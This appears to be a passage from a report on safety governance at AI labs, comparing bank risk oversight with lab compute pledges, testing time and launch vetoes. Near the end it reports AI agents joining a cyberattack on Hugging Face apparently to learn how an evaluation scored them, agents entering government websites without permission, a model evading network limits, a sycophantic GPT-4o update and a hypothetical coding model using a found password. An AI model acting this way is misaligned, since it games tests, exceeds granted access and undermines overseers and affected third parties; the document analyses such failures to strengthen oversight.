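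### When the law required a risk officer

A legal requirement allows a better test, because appointing a risk officer doesn't show special caution when the law requires it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee.

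*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them. If risk officers and committees make banks safer, risk should have fallen further at the banks getting them for the first time, but it didn't. The paper also compared banks somewhat above the $10 billion threshold with banks somewhat below it, and again found no effect.

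The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis, which they summarise in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). In 83% of those versions, the new post or committee made no significant difference to risk. Risk rose significantly in 14% and fell significantly in only 3%. Too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for a similar comparison of chief risk officers, so the evidence on committees is stronger than the evidence on officers.

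Banks did talk about risk more. The word "risk" appeared 170 times in the average bank's annual report in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, according to a 2019 paper by Balasubramanyan and colleagues. They also found strong evidence that bank risk fell after the law passed, but they couldn't attribute the fall to the new officers and committees.

The researchers couldn't tell from public documents whether a bank's risk officer really reported to the chief executive and the committee, as the law required, so they recorded only whether the bank had a risk officer. They counted any executive with "risk" in his or her title, however little power came with the job. Their results are evidence against expecting much from the post itself, but they provide little evidence about a risk officer with a protected reporting line.

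This may be why their findings differ from those of Ellul and Yerramilli, who used a broader definition under which every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008. The differences Ellul and Yerramilli found in the crisis therefore came largely from how much rank, pay and board attention those officers had. Balasubramanyan and colleagues accept this interpretation and suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having the officer or the committee. A less encouraging possibility is that Ellul and Yerramilli didn't fully remove the effect of caution, and that powerful risk officers achieve less than they seem to. Nobody has yet tested which explanation is right. Such a test would need a law or an accident that changed risk officers' power at some banks but not others.

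### Can a risk officer make a bank less safe?

Banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply after many of them appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bundle of mortgages. Dobbin (2017) argues in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that the risk officers encouraged the increase because many of them sought the highest return for a given amount of risk, which the new derivatives seemed to offer. He also points to moral licensing, people's tendency to feel free to be less careful after doing something responsible.

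The causation could also run the other way, since a bank that planned to buy more derivatives had a good reason to hire a risk officer first. Even so, a reporting line that gives a risk officer direct access to the board doesn't prevent her from being wrong about a risk, and the board may take more of that risk because she approved it.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also find that setting up a risk committee doesn't lower a bank's risk on average, but on their theory it can be valuable anyway. A bank takes risks to make money, and a good committee might help it take the risks it intends to. If so, total risk is a poor measure of the committee's value. A study of AI labs would have the same problem if it counted only delayed launches, because a good safety team might also show that a model is safe enough to release sooner.

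### Columbia and Wells Fargo

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its money. It recommended giving safety staff independent authority and funding. Even if safety engineers have their own chief, programme managers who pay for the tests can limit what the engineers examine without overruling them.

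In their 2017 report on the bank's sales scandal, the independent directors of Wells Fargo also linked the retail bank risk officer's place in the reporting lines to what information reached head office. Even a risk committee that meets often can't act on a problem that the business unit's risk officer hasn't passed on.

Both investigations started with a failure and worked backwards. This works well for finding out how a particular warning got lost, but it can't show how many organisations have the same reporting line and never suffer a disaster. The bank studies allow that comparison because they include banks that did well, but they describe each bank only with numerical data.

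### What carries over to AI labs

The finding most likely to hold for AI labs is that creating a post or a committee achieves little by itself, because any company under outside pressure can appoint someone without giving them power. Ellul and Yerramilli seriously considered whether banks had done this to please their supervisors. An AI lab that announces a head of safety gives outsiders no more reason for confidence than a bank that fills the post because the law requires it.

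The bank data are much less informative about the choice that most labs face. OpenAI's 2026 changes apparently moved safety from reporting to the chief executive to reporting to the head of research, which is roughly like having a bank's risk officer report to the head of trading. None of these studies isolates that arrangement. Six banks are also too few to show that reporting to almost any other manager is better than reporting to the chief executive, though the figures from Aebi and colleagues might suggest this if taken at face value.

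A reporting line to the board also might not help a lab as much as it seemed to help banks. When a bank's bets fail, its shareholders lose money, so even directors who care only about shareholders have a reason to listen to the risk officer. A cyberattack carried out with an AI model mostly harms outsiders, and the lab's owners may lose very little. Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and on some measures did worse. They suspect that boards had pushed banks to take profitable risks before it. A safety chief's access to directors helps most if the directors have a duty to protect people other than the owners.

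Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Ellul and Yerramilli could calculate tail risk for every bank in every year because the banks' shares traded daily. There are only a few frontier labs, with few disasters between them, and no daily price shows how close a model came to causing one. Caution is also harder to account for with so few companies. A lab whose founders worry about AI may give its safety staff more power and also release models more carefully, and with five or six labs to compare, nobody could tell how much the staff's power contributed to the careful releases. For some time, labs will have to choose reporting lines without good evidence on which ones prevent harm.

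Labs may not learn much from their own accidents either. The banks that suffered most in 1998 didn't strengthen their risk management more than other banks did. An incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face may therefore change less inside a lab than outsiders expect, unless someone checks afterwards whether the safety team has gained any power.

Bank supervisors collect detailed accounts from the companies they oversee, so a risk officer whose colleagues ignore her can remind them that the supervisor will ask the same questions. Labs face lighter supervision, so a safety chief has less outside help and depends more on the lab's own rules about her pay, budget and dismissal. Supervision also gives a company a reason to merely look compliant, but bank supervisors can at least demand the company's records.

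Speed makes review difficult at both banks and AI labs. Ellul and Yerramilli suggest that even an expert risk team may be unable to keep up with traders who change a bank's position within hours. Labs work more slowly, but some of their decisions are harder to undo. In 2006 a worried bank could still sell its mortgage securities or insure itself against losses fairly cheaply. A lab can't recall copies of a model's weights after it publishes them or someone steals them.

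The best objection to applying lessons from banking is that evaluators at AI labs need more inside knowledge than risk officers do. Many banks make similar loans and trade similar securities, so a risk officer can bring experience from one to another, but an evaluator has to understand a new model that few people outside its development team know well. The shuttle programme is a closer comparison, because its safety staff also had to understand an unusual machine. The Columbia board's remedy suits AI labs because evaluators can sit next to the researchers and still be paid from a separate budget.

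## Setting the safety budget in money, staff, computing power and time

A separate budget protects evaluators only if it covers everything they need. The Columbia board was concerned with money. An AI lab's safety staff need money too, as well as colleagues, computing power (which labs usually call compute) and enough time before launch to use it.

Money, staff, computing power and time depend on each other. In a hypothetical test, evaluators want to know whether a new model can break into computer networks. They write 100 tasks and have the model try each one ten times, because it may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Each of the 1,000 attempts takes two hours on eight chips, so the whole test needs 16,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, this costs $48,000, which any frontier lab can afford.

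The evaluators can run the test in 20 hours with 800 chips, but they need 200 hours, or more than eight days, with 80. People then have to read the records, since a model that failed only because of a typing error is more dangerous than its score indicates. Reading 1,000 records at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, which is about three working days for ten people or three weeks for two.

A lab that gives two evaluators 80 chips and nine days to test a model will launch it before they have read most of the results. More money won't help unless they can turn it into chips or trained colleagues within those nine days. New colleagues would have nothing to read until the chips finished running the tests, and adding chips would only produce unread results faster. The lab also needs time to act on the results. If the evaluators find a serious problem on day eight and the engineers need two weeks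 to fix it, the evaluators can only describe it in the launch report.

### Who hands out the chips

Frontier labs rarely have spare chips. Researchers want them for experiments and training runs, and the product team wants them for serving customers. The person who divides chips between these uses every few weeks often has more effect on safety research than the person who approves salaries.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, described how OpenAI divided computing power among its teams. The company reassessed each team's budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could request extra capacity, known as flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told one safety team when its requests had been denied, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Both were also responsible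 for getting the company's next models built.

A safety team can lose out under such a system even if everyone is fair. A product manager can say how many customers will have to wait if she doesn't get the chips, and a research manager can say how many days a training run will slip. An alignment researcher can offer only an experiment that might fail and would mostly benefit people outside the company. Each refusal may look sensible at the time, but after a year of them the team has done very little.

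Without ring-fencing, the safety team has to persuade a manager to give it chips. Ring-fencing shifts that burden to the other teams, which must persuade a named person to let them take the safety team's chips. That person shouldn't be the head of research, who could then approve his or her own request.

Managers can reasonably object that reserved chips will sit idle while safety researchers plan their next experiment. The usual answer is to lend the chips to other teams on condition that the safety team can have them back within, say, a day, even if this interrupts someone else's work. A lab should also specify the kind of chips it reserves. A large model has to run on many chips joined by a fast network, so the same number of older chips scattered across several data centres may be useless for testing it. Managers might also treat the reserved amount as a maximum and refuse every further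 request on the grounds that safety already has its share.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind on July 5, 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The company said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to solving superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

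The plan depended on compute because OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to have it align more powerful systems. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Ten months later, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came through the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

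Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Leike supported part of their account under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He gave no figures, so the claim about the 20% rests on the anonymous sources.

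Five sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true, and in both, the team had to win an argument to get any of the compute it had been publicly promised.

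After Leike left, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024), citing Wired, reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models. He too had left by August, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and promised rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", but the passages of their reply that Kahn quotes don't mention compute.

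The reorganisation made the 20% pledge harder to check because, without a Superalignment team, there was no longer a single budget that an outsider could compare with it. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reported OpenAI's explanation that it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm, and wrote that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Closer contact with other researchers may have helped individual projects get chips.

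### OpenAI's later replies

In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was devoting to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the company was keeping the commitment and that it had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. He gave no current percentage. Altman made a similar statement on X the next day, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

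| Statement | 20% of what | Over what period | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, summary | Compute secured so far | Not stated | "This effort", after introducing the team |
| July 2023, main text | Compute secured so far | Four years | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing |
| Kwon, July 2024 | Compute secured by July 2023 | Several years | AI safety across the company |
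| Altman, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety across the company |

Kwon had a point, since OpenAI did write in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But he also widened the pledge's purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. In the original announcement, OpenAI had described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on making models such as ChatGPT safer. If that existing work counts toward the pledge, OpenAI could have met some of it without changing anything.

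OpenAI's 20% promise of July 2023 covered only compute the company had secured by then, a limit that was also easy to lose sight of. Altman's post refers back to the promise without stating that limit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarised Kwon's letter as a promise of 20% of the company's computing resources over multiple years. Most readers would take that to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had, which was much more than the company had promised.

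OpenAI may not have broken the pledge as worded. The four years end in July 2027, and the main text sets no amount of compute for any particular year or team. But Kahn's sources describe a team that OpenAI had called its main bet and that didn't get the compute it was set up to use. That is a serious failure even if the company later meets the pledge's literal terms.

Elon Musk later sued OpenAI in a dispute over its mission. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Her reported testimony supports the accounts of upheaval but includes no compute figures. The jury sided with Altman in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict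 doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge, because the case was about the company's nonprofit mission.

### How much compute 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

Suppose a lab's total compute triples every year, from 100 units in the first year. The lab could reserve 20 units for safety in each of four years, or spread a single total of 20 units over the four years, using five each year.

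| Year | Total compute | Share if the lab reserves 20 units every year | Share if it spreads 20 units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The lab has 4,000 units in total over the four years, and 20% of that is 800. Reserving 20 units every year gives the safety team 80, and spreading the original 20 across all four years gives it only 20. A lab could describe any of these as "20%", although the largest is 40 times the smallest.

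If compute grows more slowly, only doubling each year, the result is less extreme: the fourth-year shares are 2.5% and about 0.6%. The shares also depend on what "secured" means. Some readers in 2023 thought it included chips OpenAI had ordered for later years, which would make the pledge much larger.

A fixed amount of compute may be enough for many alignment researchers, because many of their experiments work on small models and those with a good idea may need less compute than they asked for. Evaluators have less room to reduce their compute use, because they have to test the model that the lab will release, and larger models usually take more compute to run. If each year's model took three times as much compute to run as the previous one, a team whose fixed allowance covered 1,000 attempts in the first year could make only 37 in the fourth.

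### Writing a pledge that someone can check

A useful compute pledge states its base, its period and its unit.

The base is the total from which the lab calculates the percentage. It can be the compute the lab had when it made the promise or the compute it has each year, and only the second grows with the company. The lab should also say whether the total includes the chips that serve customers. If half of its compute goes to customers and half to research, 20% of research compute is 10% of the total.

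The budget period should be short enough to stop the lab from putting off the spending. With a four-year period, a lab can give the team nothing for three years and still claim to be on schedule. A quarterly minimum makes a shortfall visible within months. The lab can let the team carry unused compute into the next quarter, so that nobody runs pointless experiments just to meet a target.

A pledge of computing power counted in chips is hard to compare across years because chips improve. A thousand chips in 2023 could do much less than a thousand in 2026. Better units are chip-hours on a named type of chip, or a share of all the calculations the lab's computers perform.

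A lab could put all this in a few lines: "In every quarter from January 2027 to December 2030, the teams on a published list will receive at least 20% of the chip-hours the company uses, including those used for customers, adjusted for chip speed. The finance department will measure this share and report it to the board. If the teams get less, the company will make up the difference in the next quarter." The 20% is only an example, and a lab that can't spare that much would do better to promise 5% in these terms than 20% in the terms OpenAI used.

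### Spending a third of the research budget on safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this spending to be comparable to spending on making the systems more capable.

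The proposal sets safety spending as a share of the current budget, which is a better base than OpenAI's because it grows when the budget does. The proposal also applies to every large company. If only one lab spent a third of its research money on safety, it might fall behind competitors that spent 5%, and they would then build the most powerful models with less care. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give risk management appropriate resources but doesn't set a percentage.

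People who think the danger is small will see a third as wasteful. Goldman names Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the researchers who think the AI safety community exaggerates the threat to humanity. A lab also probably couldn't spend so much well at short notice, because few people have the necessary training and new teams need time to find useful work.

Deciding what counts as safety is harder, because much of the work also improves the product. Goldman notes that researchers who set out to control future systems developed some of the best methods for stopping current ones from writing malware or abusive text. Customers also want models that follow instructions, and any company would protect its model weights from competitors.

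Suppose a lab spends $3 billion a year on research and development. This includes $60 million for dangerous-capability evaluations and containment, $90 million for alignment research, $250 million for security and $600 million for post-training that makes answers more accurate and less offensive. Safety makes up 5% of the budget if only the first two count, but a third if all four do, in which case the lab meets the target without hiring anyone.

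Both totals are honest, since security does prevent theft and an inaccurate answer about medicine can hurt someone. The lab should therefore publish both a narrow total and a broad one. The narrow total would cover only work that the lab would drop if it cared only about sales. Managers would still argue about whether individual projects qualify, but if the broad total rose while the narrow one stayed the same, outsiders could see that the lab might only be relabelling existing work.

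### Counting safety staff

Staff numbers also depend on what counts as safety work. The best-known figures come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 remained by August.

This estimate comes from one former employee, who had already left the company when he gave it but still had friends there. It also covers only one kind of safety work. Kokotajlo said that other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models and that some former Superalignment members were doing similar research on other teams. Two months later, Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left. Readers of that version could easily think the estimate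 covered the whole safety function.

Even for the 30, headcount doesn't fully measure the loss, because those who left included both leaders of Superalignment and, later, Schulman. A lab could replace all 14 within a year and still have nobody who could win an argument over how chips are allocated.

Team names are also an unreliable guide to the number of alignment researchers. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven employees when the company disbanded it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created the team to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so counting those seven as alignment researchers would overestimate how many people were working on the technical problem.

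A better count would group staff by the kind of work they do and include only the time they spend on it. An evaluator who spends half her week helping to train the next model would count as half. The count should also report vacancies, since newly funded posts add no testing capacity until someone fills them.

### Days before launch

OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to sources cited by Meyer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing from months to days. The newspaper wrote that testers had six months with GPT-4, while some had less than a week with the newer o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

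OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and a spokesperson denied that the company had become less rigorous. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the number of days spent testing may not reflect how much a team learns. A team that has already prepared its tests and run them on earlier versions of a model may learn more in nine days than an unprepared team learns in a month. With enough chips, automation can also shorten the hypothetical eight-day test to one day.

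But automated tests are best at finding what their designers expected. People need time to notice odd behaviour, think of an explanation and design a new test. If testers did need two months to find some of GPT-4's abilities, a very short testing period is worrying, however efficient the software is.

There is little public evidence of how long 2026 models were tested. Mark Chen told OpenAI's staff in July that release cycles had become much shorter, and David Robinson complained of a rush from launch to launch, but neither said how many days a model was tested. No figure equivalent to GPT-4o's nine days has become public.

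Like compute, testing time needs a clear definition. It should start when evaluators have a near-final version of the model and the chips to test it, and restart if researchers change the model substantially. A lab can protect this time by tying the launch date to it. If evaluators are entitled to 30 days and get the model a week late, the launch moves back a week.

Some of the time has to come before testing begins. The attack on Hugging Face started inside an evaluation, so staff needed time beforehand to make sure the model couldn't get out of the test environment. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A lab can avoid the danger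 Bonta described by budgeting days and engineers to check the environment before the first test.

### What labs disclosed in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, an unusually concrete figure. Those engineers could no longer build features to sell, but moving them was faster than hiring 150 people.

The number alone is limited evidence of any gain to the safety function. Security engineers can protect model weights and test environments, but reliability work often means keeping a service running, and privacy work protects customers' data. A company might do all of this for commercial reasons. Product engineers also aren't necessarily good at alignment research or dangerous-capability evaluations. An outsider would need to know how many of the 150 went to each kind of work, whether they moved permanently and who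 now sets their goals to judge the effect. The 150 can't be meaningfully compared with Kokotajlo's 16 because the two groups do different jobs.

OpenAI made a vaguer commitment after the attack on Hugging Face. It promised to build stronger controls and more isolated test environments, and said it was "investing significantly more" so it could step in sooner when models misbehave. The Los Angeles Times reports no amount. Without last year's spending figure, outsiders can't tell how large the increase is, and the company could keep its promise by buying monitoring software while its evaluators still waited for chips.

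No frontier lab regularly publishes the figures that would settle such questions:

- the share of its compute that safety staff use, with the total it is a share of
- what it spends on safety, by kind of work
- how many people do each kind of safety work
- how many days evaluators had with the near-final version of each model
- how many of the safety teams' requests for compute managers refused.

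Labs have a reason to keep some budget details private. A competitor who knew a lab's total compute could estimate the size of its next model, and details of its security spending might help an attacker. Percentages and testing days reveal much less. A lab could publish the share of chip-hours its evaluators used last quarter without saying how many chips it owns, and it could include the number of testing days in the safety report it already releases with a model.

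## Deciding who can stop a training run or a launch

Even if evaluators have ample compute and a month to test a model, the lab may still release it on schedule after they find something alarming. Their findings only matter if someone can stop the training run or launch, and if the people who want to continue can't simply ignore that person.

### Four decision rights

A lab can truthfully say that its safety staff take part in launch decisions when their chief has any of four very different powers.

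1. Advice. The safety chief gives her opinion, and the manager in charge of the launch decides.
2. Required sign-off. The launch can't go ahead without her signature, but a senior product executive can waive it in writing.
3. A veto that the chief executive can overrule. No other manager can launch the model over her objection.
4. A veto that only the board can overrule. The chief executive must persuade the directors or wait.

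Suppose a lab plans to release a coding model on Friday. Evaluators gave the model the same repair task 200 times, and three times it used a password it found in a file to access a system it hadn't been told to use. The research team blames ambiguous instructions. The evaluators think the model will do the same to customers, and they want three weeks to run a clearer test. The safety chief agrees.

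| Her power | Who must act to launch on Friday anyway | What the record shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nobody, since the launch manager can ignore her | Perhaps an email |
| Required sign-off | The chief product officer, by waiving her signature | The waiver and the officer's name |
| Veto, chief executive can overrule | The chief executive | Her objection, the test result and the chief executive's written reasons |
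| Veto, only the board can overrule | A majority of the directors | The same papers, plus the minutes and the vote |

The decision-makers lower in the table care less about Friday's deadline, but they also know less about the model. A director may first hear about the password on the call where she has to vote. If only the board can overrule a veto, the lab therefore needs a rule for convening the directors within days, and they should hear from both the evaluators and the researchers.

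Requiring the safety chief's sign-off has an advantage over giving her a veto, because the launch has to wait if she is ill or hasn't received the results. With only a veto, the model can ship before she knows there is anything to object to. A lab can get the benefits of both by requiring her signature and letting only the chief executive or the board waive it.

The record is useful even when her objection is overruled. If the model later breaks into a customer's system, investigators can find out who accepted the risk and why. If she can only give advice, the launch manager may honestly say that he never took her email as an objection.

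Staff need to be able to stop a training run faster than a launch, because problems can start in the middle of the night. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one, so a short pause mainly leaves chips idle. A lab could let any evaluator or security engineer on duty pause a run for 72 hours without asking permission. The safety chief could extend the pause to two weeks, after which the chief executive or the board would have to decide. The same right to pause should cover tests and internal use of a model.

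### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis published by the research institute GovAI. AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the post in 2024. If he still holds it, he probably checks compliance for some research that he is also responsible for.

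An officer who enforces a policy can stop only what the policy forbids, and Anthropic changed what its policy forbids in February 2026. The policy's first version, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

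That pledge always had exceptions. Williams and Freund found that the original let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went further and allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also covered cases where a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready. The company promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level, which left room for measures other than a pause.

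Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic's main argument was that pausing while others carried on would not make the industry safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

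Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty. If passing a threshold may force a company to stop, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't quite passed. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was already becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like.

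The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards, but the strictest future ones, such as protecting model weights from the best-resourced governments, become industry recommendations. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

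Under these rules, the strongest check applies when executives justify going ahead partly by citing marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Williams and Freund report that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must then approve the Risk Report. This resembles a sign-off that no executive can waive, but executives can avoid it by arguing instead that the model is acceptably safe in absolute terms. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler rule under which the board would have to approve deploying any model above a certain capability level.

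Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. The April 2 revision says that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which Anthropic says was already true of version 3.0. This doesn't give the safety staff a right to demand a pause. Later that month, Anthropic authorised the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective July 8, 2026 still says that the company can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

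In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises others had relied on and will make future promises harder to believe, though he thanks the company for admitting the change in advance. In a second post, he says the new policy gives vetoes over big capability advances to the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust. He doubts that the rest of the policy binds Anthropic much, because the company can rewrite it at any time.

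Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They came to accept it partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken their rules without publishing anything in return.

Both sides mostly discuss whether outsiders can trust Anthropic. The pledge also mattered inside the company, because an officer is in a stronger position with a rule to cite. Under the old policy, executives who wanted to continue would have had to invoke an exception and defend it. Under the new one, the safety staff have to persuade them to stop.

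### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's equivalent of the officer is a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. When the company introduced its Preparedness Framework in 2023, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms and could overrule their recommendations, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The chief executive answered to the board.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group as company leaders from several departments who recommend what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's announcement of the update says the group can recommend a launch, more testing or stronger protections. The group therefore has the first of the four kinds of power, advice, although it advises senior people through a formal process. Obsolete noted in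 April 2025 that the framework doesn't name the members. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many of them are also responsible for launch dates.

The framework contains a stricter rule that applies whether or not anyone objects. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, and for AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

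In theory, a rule like this is strong because the safety chief doesn't need to confront anyone. But people inside the company still judge whether a model has reached Critical and when the safeguards are good enough to resume. OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of its cyber skills. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company named it the first model to reach the Critical cyber threshold. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers. The new safeguards may have been good enough, but OpenAI made that judgement itself, and it wanted to sell the model.

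### The GPT-4o update

The framework's rules don't cover many of a lab's decisions, including one that OpenAI got wrong ten days after updating the rules. On April 25, 2025, the company released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which is known as sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it before the full launch liked it. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before release said that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the experts had no measurements to support their impression. The company launched the update because users had liked it, and later admitted that this was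 the wrong call.

The favourable evidence was weaker than it looked, because OpenAI relied on users' approval to judge a model it had partly trained to win that approval. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped make the model sycophantic. The testers' unease, though vague, was more independent evidence.

OpenAI didn't name the person who decided to launch. There was no known public pressure on that decision, but users complained loudly once they had the model. The testers apparently could only advise. OpenAI later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user figures look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely. This gives testers' impressions more weight, but OpenAI would protect testers better if it also said who can block a launch and who can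 overrule that person.

### The Hugging Face attack and the training pauses

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation, so it did not involve a launch decision. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* describes the attack as the most high-profile of several incidents involving OpenAI's models. METR, which tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (copies of a model that each work through a task alone) joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

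The attack lasted from a Saturday to the following Monday. Hugging Face disclosed it that Thursday, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Even a veto that only the board could overrule wouldn't have helped during the attack, because nobody who held one knew there was anything to stop. It would have helped to give an engineer on duty the right to shut down a suspicious test, along with monitoring good enough to alert them.

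On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again in September. The Associated Press (2026) links the pause to the company's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. The Korea Times links it to a different incident, in which a model that wasn't supposed to have internet access used a flaw in the network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot. Both incidents may have contributed, but they suggest different motives for the pause. The chatbot incident was a new technical failure that OpenAI had to fix before it could train safely. The website break-ins had also become a diplomatic embarrassment,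 because one happened in June and Australia's government heard nothing until September.

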